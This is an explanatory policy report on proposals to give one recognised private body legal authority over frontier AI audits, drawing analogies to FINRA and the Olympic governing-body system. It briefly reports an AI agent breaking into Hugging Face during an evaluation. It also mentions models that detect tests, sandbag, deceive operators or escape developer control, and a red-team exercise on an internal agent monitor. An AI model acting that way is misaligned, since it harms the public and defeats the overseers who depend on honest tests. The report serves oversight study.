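# Giving one private body legal authority over frontier AI audits

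## What a recognised private audit body is, and who proposes one for AI

A recognised private audit body is a private organisation that a statute, or an agency acting under one, names to write the standards for an industry and check whether companies meet them. The government supervises the body but does not run it. The United States already uses similar private bodies in stockbroking, electricity reliability, horseracing and Olympic sport. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing one for the most capable AI systems. The heads of several competing companies praised the proposal within days.

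### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A law needs a more precise definition, and drafters in Congress have mostly based theirs on money. In a House discussion draft summarised by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, a "large" frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes, has two tests: the computing used to train the system must have cost more than $100 million, and a company that provides the system to outside customers must have taken in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Hassabis would count a model as frontier-class if it passed certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, and would call any company with such a model a "Frontier Lab".

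A revenue threshold is easy to check, but it would miss a company with little revenue and a dangerous model. Benchmark scores track the danger more closely. But under Hassabis's plan the new body would choose the benchmarks and set the thresholds, so it would largely decide which companies it has authority over.

A standard is a written requirement or test method used to judge a developer or a model. For example, a standard could require that a model not give usable help with making a pathogen, and specify how to test for this. An audit is an examination by an outside party, with access to non-public information, of whether the developer or model meets the standard. Without access granted by the company, an auditor could question a chatbot that is on sale but could not read the company's internal test results or try the model with its safeguards off.

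The recorded result of an audit, called a finding, has an effect only when a law attaches a consequence to it. The American AI Security Act, a House bill that Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November, would do this, although its reviewer is a government agency. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before deploying a model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

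AI developers already hire private laboratories to test their models, and a developer that dislikes a result can hire a different laboratory next time. The developer loses that choice when a private body holds a public function, because the legislature has decided whose standards apply and what happens to developers that fail them. Two terms recur in the American debate. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for that industry under government supervision. An independent verification organisation is a private assessor that the government licenses or designates to check AI developers, usually as one of several.

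### The four elements

The full arrangement has four elements. US law on Olympic sport combines all four, and the laws on brokers, electricity reliability and horseracing contain some of them. No AI bill published by early December 2026 appears to combine all four, so the full package for AI is pieced together from existing statutes and partial proposals.

The legislature, or an agency it authorises, recognises a single organisation to set the standards and run or commission the audits. A supervising agency reviews that body's rules and decisions and can withdraw its recognition. A developer that finds the standards too strict cannot choose a more lenient assessor. It perhaps could under the FRONTIER Act in the House or SB 813 in California, whose sponsors favour several licensed verification organisations.

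The body has to have a grievance procedure, its own process for hearing complaints about its conduct or decisions, because its staff will make mistakes. They may, for example, run a test badly or send in an auditor who used to work for a competitor. The statute often adds a rule of exhaustion, which requires complainants to finish the body's process before going to an outside tribunal.

Disputes that the internal process doesn't resolve go to mandatory arbitration. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose award binds both sides, and a court can set the award aside only on limited grounds. Most parties to arbitration agreed to it in a contract, but here the statute would require it, so a developer that failed an audit would have to argue its case before arbitrators whether or not it had agreed to do so.

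Congress would expressly withhold a private right of action, meaning that private parties could not sue to enforce the statute. Suppose the body skipped a step in an audit and the model later helped someone break into a hospital's network. The hospital could not sue for breach of the audit statute. It could still sue the developer for negligence under state law, unless Congress also granted immunity, which protects a defendant whatever law the claim rests on.

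### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis modelled his proposed "Standards Body" on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe FINRA as the industry-funded organisation that oversees brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Standards Body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, since the body would have to compete for scarce engineers and pay for the computing needed for large-scale tests.

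The body would write the assessment protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests that touch national security. The subjects Hassabis lists include cybersecurity, biological threats, and whether a model tries to get round its safeguards or deceives its operators. At first the developers would help design the tests. Later the body would build its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them. He suggests revising the tests perhaps every quarter, much more often than most regulators revise their rules.

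At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the US market, including foreign and openly released models. Models below the frontier would stay exempt. Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted the body operational "before year-end".

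He really addresses only one of the four elements, the single body, though he also wants the government to encourage a wider field of third-party auditors to help with assessments. He does not discuss grievances, arbitration or private lawsuits. He also does not name the agency that would supervise the body, or say who would decide that the protocol was good enough to become compulsory.

These gaps matter little while the scheme is voluntary, because a developer that thinks the body has botched a test can ignore the result and release the model. Once the scheme is mandatory, a failing result would shut the developer out of the American market. The developer would then want a quick way to appeal, and people exposed to the risk would want to know what they could do about a model that wrongly passed. A bill would have to settle both problems, though the essay is too short to do so.

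A scheme built around release could also miss dangers that arise earlier. A week after the essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. A review in the 30 days before release might have come too late for that model, or not happened at all. To catch such cases, the body would need access to models while companies are still training and testing them, which is much more intrusive than what Hassabis described.

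His case for industry money, however, looks stronger after the autumn. The federal office that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the office had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. An industry levy could easily exceed the office's budget. But a private body also needs a competent public supervisor, and if this office took that role, the same facts would count against the plan.

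### Who supports it, and what his rivals want

The proposal's reception was unusually warm. Fortune (2026) listed Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box among its supporters, and reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both called it thoughtful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This praise should be discounted somewhat, because a company risks very little by endorsing a scheme that starts out voluntary, and, as Axios points out, the largest developers already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, while start-ups do not. Critics therefore fear regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The exemption for non-frontier models reduces this worry but does not remove it, since a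 small company would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

The heads of the three leading laboratories agree that outsiders should test models before release, but disagree about who should have final authority. Altman wants an international forum under American leadership, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government having the power from the start to block releases.

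Amodei's position is closer to Hassabis's than the aviation comparison suggests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei insists that the power to block models belong to the government, that it cover only four named risks, and that the law guard against political favouritism in its use. He would let either a federal agency or a set of private organisations, authorised and inspected by the government, do the testing. He disagrees with Hassabis about whether there should be a single private auditor and whether its verdict alone should keep a model off the market. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill along these lines, with outside evaluators registered at the Department of Commerce.

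Amodei went further on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the new outline keeps the independent tests and the power to block, and adds risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. These measures address the problem of unreleased models much better than a pre-release review does. Amodei also takes a position on lawsuits, which Hassabis did not. Companies would remain liable under existing tort law for the harm they cause, even if they had complied with every new rule, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Congress could adopt that position and still bar private suits under the audit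 statute itself.

### The administration: a plan, an accord and a task force

On 17 July, three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported a Trump administration plan for a FINRA-like body. The administration had publicly resisted anything resembling "an FDA for AI", but Axios reported that officials privately admitted a wholly hands-off approach could not last. Fears about cyberattacks had already led them to intervene twice that summer, over models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. An industry-funded body under federal oversight is attractive because it would give them some control without a new federal regulator.

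The administration's public measures were less strict. An executive order of 2 June had already told agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Federal policy therefore included something similar to the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's scheme before he proposed it, but with the government as the examiner instead of a private body.

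The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI) followed on 29 September, signed by the president, Altman, Amodei, Musk and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves open the possibility of later regulation. It gives no auditor legal authority, so a company that ignores a finding breaks only a promise, though the use of external auditors may be a step towards a recognised body. Amodei, who welcomed the accord, similarly argued in November that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

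On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due by about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

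Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so he knows the model from the government's side. This is suggestive but weak evidence of what he will recommend. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the task force's charter treats industry as the main manager of risk and asks for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". A body with compulsory powers over developers would almost certainly need a new statute. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has also argued that consumer-protection and product-liability law can already deal with harms from AI. That view gives him less reason to want a new audit statute or immunity for developers.

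### Congress and the states in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take over in January, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted for an audit bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but an override would be pretty hard. The administration has so far opposed binding safety mandates, so a veto is a real possibility.

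The proposals differ in whom they would trust to do the checking. Several rely on the government. Gottheimer and Lawler would send models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, with a possible 30 more. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, an argument that bears directly on any private body. Hassabis would presumably answer by pointing to the partnership with federal agencies and the National Labs. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has outlined a National AI Charter Authority modelled on bank regulation, under which companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not yet define "AI company".

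Others would divide the work between government and private bodies. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop enforceable standards, and wants independent audits before release. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* discusses her six principles alongside the CLAIM Act, a House draft from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan's draft would create a new federal right to sue developers when their systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. That conflicts with the fourth element, at least in spirit, although a statute could bar suits over audits and still allow suits over harm. Trahan is also reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author.

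Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), announced another on 19 November. Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House would ban superintelligence outright. None of the published summaries gives one private organisation authority over audits.

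On 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation. Lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate should have a new committee on AI. Nat Purser, of a research institute that wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because the states had begun to act.

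The most relevant state law is Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. At least some developers will therefore need outside auditors even if Congress does not act, though a federal law could override that requirement. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on third-party audits, whereas the version in Trahan's revised summary of 19 November would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal rule does. Trahan has not yet published the revised text.

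## Standards, audits and findings: what the body would decide

An audit involves five jobs: defining which models the law covers, writing the standards, carrying out the audits, issuing the findings, and deciding what happens to a developer that fails. Congress could give one private body all five jobs, or only one or two. Each job needs different expertise and different access to the developer, so a body that does one well could easily be wrong for another.

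### The five functions

The body would need the least access to decide which models the law covers. An accountant could apply a revenue threshold, while a capability threshold would require people who can run benchmarks, usually through an API, the interface that lets outside software send a model questions and collect its answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. As the best systems improve, a model could drop out of coverage without becoming any safer. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 instead covers a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would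 cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing. To find models that a company has not disclosed, the body would need records of how the company uses its computing power.

Writing the standards needs specialists in each danger, such as virologists and security researchers, and people who understand measurement. It also needs intelligence about real attackers, some of it classified. The work carries more power than it appears to. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, that whoever defines the benchmark for AI self-improvement defines what counts as dangerous, and that this gives more lasting influence than the statute does. Defining other tests gives similar influence. Suppose a standard requires that a model be unable to break into a hospital's network. Whether a model passes could depend on technical details, such as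 whether the testers give it one attempt or a thousand and which hacking tools they let it use.

Carrying out the audit generally needs the most access, though how much depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of the audited model's internals they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals when measuring whether a model's predictions differed between two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. For detecting lies by large language models, seeing one internal layer gave most of the benefit, and seeing more layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of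 lie.

Goyal and colleagues built small classifiers for the fairness and substitution tests, so their results are only a rough guide to auditing a frontier model. Still, the results suggest that a statute should match auditors' access to the question each audit is meant to answer instead of fixing one level for every audit. The body could also commission audits from outside laboratories. It would then need fewer virologists and hackers of its own, but still enough to recognise a badly run test.

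A finding requires judgement as well as a test score. Someone has to decide whether four break-ins in a hundred attempts amount to a failure, how certain the result is, and how much of it the public may read. Whoever decides needs the whole evidence file and enough independence to write an unwelcome conclusion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer see a report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. In practice, there is little consensus on how evaluators should disclose their results or how anyone should act on them, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

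To attach consequences to a finding, a body needs legal authority, the full finding with the developer's reply, and the ability to weigh the downsides of delay against the harm. Khan calls audits and disclosure the "detection layer" of a law and liability its "consequence layer", and argues that detection without a defined consequence doesn't bind anyone. Under OpenAI's proposal, a federal office would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would make the scheme weakest when the office had the most work, and Khan suggests a limited extension instead.

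Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, but would not let them stop a model themselves. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten either damage above $1 billion or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control would count. Senator Cantwell's proposed audits would have much more force. Under her plan, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), no covered model should be released until an auditor has confirmed that it meets the standards. Hassabis's compulsory stage would also make release depend on the private body's test, although the Constitution limits how much of this power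 Congress can hand over.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from three weeks of questions through an API to a permanent team with access to every server. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What auditors examine | Time | Main access | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; company statements and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems, abilities that only skilled testers can draw out |
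| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices | Months at least | A partial view of model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything the company does | Several years | A full view of all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware suppliers |
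| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including the tools used for checking | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1 the auditors largely take the company's word for what they cannot test. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 they would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 is designed to catch most concealment, and someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. AAL-4 assumes a well-resourced company that is actively trying to cheat. It is meant for very high-stakes uses, such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

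Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that several bills use as a threshold, so for the largest developers, staff time and the exposure of secrets are probably bigger obstacles than the fee.

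Hassabis's review of up to 30 days is long enough only for AAL-1, and at that level a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a properly built test network has shown that it can do so, whatever the company claims, but a model that doesn't break in may still have the ability, because the auditors may not have known how to draw it out. A law that let models onto the market once they passed would rely on the weaker evidence. The body would need access to unfinished models anyway, to catch dangers before release, and that access would also let it start work months earlier and make a pass more informative.

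### What current assessments lack

Brundage and colleagues reviewed the outside assessments existing in December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Those with more access usually worked under ad hoc confidential contracts, and published reports often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name. Companies frequently updated their systems without having evaluators reassess them. The assessments concentrated on models and rarely covered how a company was run, including how well it controlled its internal systems. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

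In March 2026 a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking parts of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning one where the evaluator has access similar to an employee's.

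The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was more constrained. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. Charnock and colleagues say the incident was so large that the researchers had AI agents do much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable. The investigation was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, and it was the only outside investigation of one of the year's most serious AI incidents.

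Most of those limits came from the terms of access, so better technique would not have fixed them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, notes that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. It proposes that each company commit to several years of funding and model access in the same agreement, including access to unreleased systems, so that no company could quietly withdraw either. A statute could impose both duties directly, which is one of the stronger reasons for giving an auditor legal authority.

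### Why a model is harder to audit than a broker or an athlete

Unlike an anti-doping laboratory, an AI auditor has no unchanging sample to test for listed substances. It also lacks what a brokerage examiner has when checking accounts, which is a set of rules that will mean much the same thing next year.

AI benchmarks quickly become less useful because they can't distinguish the leading models once all of them score near the top. Nguyen and colleagues add that evaluators do not report the uncertainty in their results. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, or score below its real ability. Auditors at AAL-2 would use the model's internals to look for these behaviors, which a reviewer with only API access could easily miss.

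After release, a developer can also make a model more dangerous without retraining it, by connecting it to a new tool, loosening a filter or rewriting its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound finding could become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. Software would monitor for rapid changes, a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and auditors would examine slower-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year. A favourable finding about a company's best-known product could also be accurate but provide little information about an internal model with wider permissions.

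Nguyen and colleagues similarly want the body to certify a company's processes and monitoring, rather than a single model at one point in time. This makes sense for systems that change often, but the verdict is vaguer. Whether a company manages changes well is much more debatable than whether a model broke into a test network, so developers could more easily dispute a bad result.

Some findings will be too dangerous to publish. A detailed account of a failed cyber test, for example, could show an attacker what to try. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset. They propose an unclassified rating for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. A small group with security clearances inside the intelligence community would help refine the tests, but the government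 would not write them. The developer's staff might lack the clearance to see the evidence against their model, which would make it hard for them to contest the result.

Nguyen and colleagues predict that the body would also become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, because it would have access to unreleased models from every leading developer. The prediction is plausible, since thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues.

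The body could reduce the danger by working on the developers' premises and keeping no copies of their models. Developers might then watch the tests and learn how to pass them. In principle, a secure computing environment can hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer. OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside normal use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

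### Who should write the standards

Nguyen and colleagues would have different institutions, with different funding, handle the specifications, the testing infrastructure and the evaluations. The specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would receive no industry money. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. The article's example pairs RAND, which has experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil and political rights.

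With any industry-funded body, there is a danger that companies could influence the definition of a safe model by paying for the work. This plan would prevent that, but it would make coordination harder. If a specification proved untestable, several organisations would have to agree on a fix, possibly in the middle of a 30-day review. A single recognised body could still fit the plan if it wrote the specifications and commissioned the rest, but it could not pay for the writing with the industry money Hassabis has in mind.

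The main argument for having a private body write the standards is speed. Such a body could probably revise them quarterly, as Hassabis suggests, whereas a federal agency that makes binding rules generally has to publish a draft, take comments and explain each change. Governments also struggle to recruit and keep people who understand the newest models.

Private organisations can be slow too. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, which is not a government agency. They found that these bodies have good reputations and robust procedures but struggle to keep up with AI development. They would leave well-understood problems to these bodies and have newer, more agile partners write the detailed specifications at the leading edge. Their case study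 was bias in language models, so the conclusion may not fully apply to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The argument for having government set the standards is about legitimacy. On 16 September 2026 a coalition of twenty organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The signatories argued that the companies had repeatedly released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also wanted compulsory, independent audits. These demands would still allow a private auditor, or even a private standards body that is truly separate from the industry. But if developers paid for the body and helped design its first tests, as Hassabis proposes, the signatories could reasonably say that the companies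 were still writing their own rules.

Khan also makes a practical argument for public assessors. With only about five frontier developers, the government could examine them directly, and might start sooner than a new private profession could. She concedes that the government currently lacks the model access, methods and talent. Where industry helps develop the methods, she wants them published and independently validated, with a public body deciding the final text.

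Dividing the work is probably best. Congress or a federal agency could decide which harms a model must not make possible and how much risk is tolerable, and the private body could write and revise the test methods. The supervising agency would still have to review those methods, since the number of attempts or the choice of tools can change which models pass. If the agency had to approve every revision in advance, the private body would lose much of its speed. The agency could instead let routine changes take effect at once and strike down bad ones later, if it had staff who could recognise them.

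### A failed test six days before release

Suppose Congress has made the review compulsory, and a frontier developer submits a new model to the recognised body on day 1, planning to release it on day 30. The body's cyber standard requires that the model be unable to break into a company network without human help.

On day 24 the body reports that the model failed because it broke into a simulated network during the test. The developer accepts that this happened, but says the auditors had switched off a filter that the released product will include. The body stands by its finding. The developer has told customers the model will be available on day 30, and has not changed the date.

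## Recognition: how a statute gives a private body public functions

The legal status of whoever ran the failed test determines whether that model stays off the market. If the developer had hired an ordinary testing laboratory to run the same test, the finding would only be advice, and the developer could release the model on day 30 as planned. If a statute made release depend on the recognised body's finding, the developer would have to wait or get the finding changed.

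Recognition is the legal act of naming a private organisation to hold specified public functions. Recognition alone compels nobody, so the law also needs a rule that requires companies to deal with the organisation. Under the Securities Exchange Act, for example, one section lets the SEC register an association such as FINRA, and another bars most brokers from trading unless they belong to one. If an AI law named a standards body but did not require developers to submit their models, the body would have little power over them.

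### What recognition is not

A legislature can also involve private organisations in public work in several weaker ways, which are easy to confuse with recognition.

A charter gives an organisation legal existence. The U.S. Code's *Patriotic and National Observances, Ceremonies, and Organizations* includes a charter for the United States Submarine Veterans of World War II, right after the Olympic chapter. It covers matters such as membership, the governing body and the annual report. A charter like this gives a group no authority over outsiders. The Olympic Committee also has a charter, but its public functions come from other sections of its chapter.

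A licence lifts a prohibition for anyone who qualifies. A medical licence lets a doctor practise but gives her no authority over other doctors. The licensed verification organisations in some AI bills come closer to recognition, because their findings could have legal effects for a developer. However, none of them would be the only body with that role.

An accreditation body judges whether a laboratory is competent by checking that it has trained staff, sound methods and reliable equipment. Accreditation does not oblige anyone to use the laboratory or act on its results, although a separate law may.

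Under a contract, the government buys a service but keeps the power to make decisions. If the federal AI testing office hired a company to attack a model, the company would report to the office and have no role after the contract ended.

Governments also adopt private standards by reference. For example, a regulator can make a privately written fire code binding by citing it in a regulation. Under US federal rules, the regulator adopts one particular edition, and a later edition has no legal force until the regulator adopts it too. This delay is tolerable for fire codes, but if a private body revised its AI tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, the law could soon be several editions behind.

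### How Congress built the Olympic system

Under the Ted Stevens Olympic and Amateur Sports Act, Congress charters a private corporation, the United States Olympic and Paralympic Committee, which in turn certifies a national governing body for each sport, such as USA Gymnastics. Congress first chartered the Committee in 1950 and gave it most of its present structure in 1978. In 2020 Congress changed "recognize" to "certify" in most places in the Act, but both words describe the same kind of status.

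The Committee's purposes under the U.S. Code include "exclusive jurisdiction" over American participation in the Olympic, Paralympic, Pan-American and Parapan American Games. It has perpetual existence and must stay non-profit and non-political. Before changing its constitution, it must publish the proposal and take comments for at least 60 days, but it needs no agency's approval.

Congress also gave the Committee valuable rights to sell. The U.S. Code's *Exclusive right to name, seals, emblems, and badges* gives it control of the word "Olympic" and the five rings. The Committee can let sponsors use them and can sue most people who use them commercially without its consent. An AI audit body would have no comparable asset. It could license a mark to developers whose models passed its tests, but then it would earn more by passing more models. A levy on developers would avoid that incentive.

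Under the U.S. Code, the Committee "may not certify more than 1 national governing body" for each sport, and it does not have to certify any. Before certifying an applicant, it must hold at least two public hearings and write to every other amateur organisation it knows of in that sport. It then has 61 days to recommend the new body to the international federation as the representative of the United States. That recommendation helps explain why the monopoly works. Rival clubs can still organise races, but an athlete who wants to reach the Olympics generally has to go through the certified body.

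The U.S. Code lists 19 criteria that an applicant must meet and keep meeting. The applicant must be a non-profit corporation with the money and management to do the job. It must control its own affairs and be "free from outside restraint", though since 2020 this autonomy has not exempted it from oversight. Athletes elected by other athletes must hold at least a third of the votes on its board. It must use fair, written criteria to select teams, publish them in time, and apply them consistently. Each year it must report to the Committee its finances and any pending or settled legal claims or complaints against it.

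This list also includes several of the arrangement's four elements. A governing body must provide for the "prompt and equitable resolution of grievances" from its members. It must give an athlete notice and an opportunity for a hearing before declaring the athlete ineligible. It "agrees to submit to binding arbitration" over its own certification if the Committee demands it, and over an athlete's opportunity to compete if either the Committee or the athlete demands it.

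The arbitration clause requires the governing body to arbitrate as a condition of its status, and gives the athlete a right to invoke that duty. Congress could likewise require an AI audit body to agree, as a condition of recognition, to arbitrate whenever a developer asked. This would be easier to justify than forcing an unwilling developer to arbitrate. But if the developer could choose between arbitration and a court, it would presumably pick whichever seemed more favourable.

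The one-third rule is harder to copy for AI. In sport, the people a governing body regulates are mostly the people it could hurt, so giving athletes votes represents both groups. The companies an AI body regulates are a different group from the people a dangerous model could harm. A bill that reserved a third of the board for "those governed" would therefore give those seats to OpenAI and its competitors.

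Once certified, a body can represent the country in its international federation, set eligibility procedures, run national championships and recommend athletes for the Games. It also decides who may hold an international competition in the United States, but Congress limited this power. Under the U.S. Code, the body must approve an event if the organiser meets the listed requirements, such as qualified officials and proper medical supervision, unless "clear and convincing evidence" shows that the event would be detrimental to the sport. Any fee must be reasonable and non-discriminatory. Schools, colleges and the armed forces keep control of competitions restricted to their own athletes.

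An AI law would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof in doubtful cases. Under the Olympic rule, a model would go on sale unless the body could show strong evidence of danger. That rule is reasonable for a track meet, but a three-week test of a new model will often leave uncertainty, and the harm could be much greater. A bill could instead make the developer prove that the model meets the standard.

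An athlete cannot sue for a breach of the Act itself but may still have a negligence claim. The U.S. Code lets the Committee "sue and be sued", but adds that nothing in the chapter shall "create a private right of action". When Congress added duties to protect athletes in 2020, it stated that they did not displace the Committee's duty of care under state law.

### How an Olympic governing body loses its status

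The Act provides four ways to remove a governing body or at least put it at risk. A member, or anyone eligible to be one, can file a complaint. According to the U.S. Code, the Committee must then hold a hearing within 90 days. If it finds a violation, it must either revoke the body's status or put it on probation for up to 180 days. It can extend the probation only if the body proves that the delay is not its fault.

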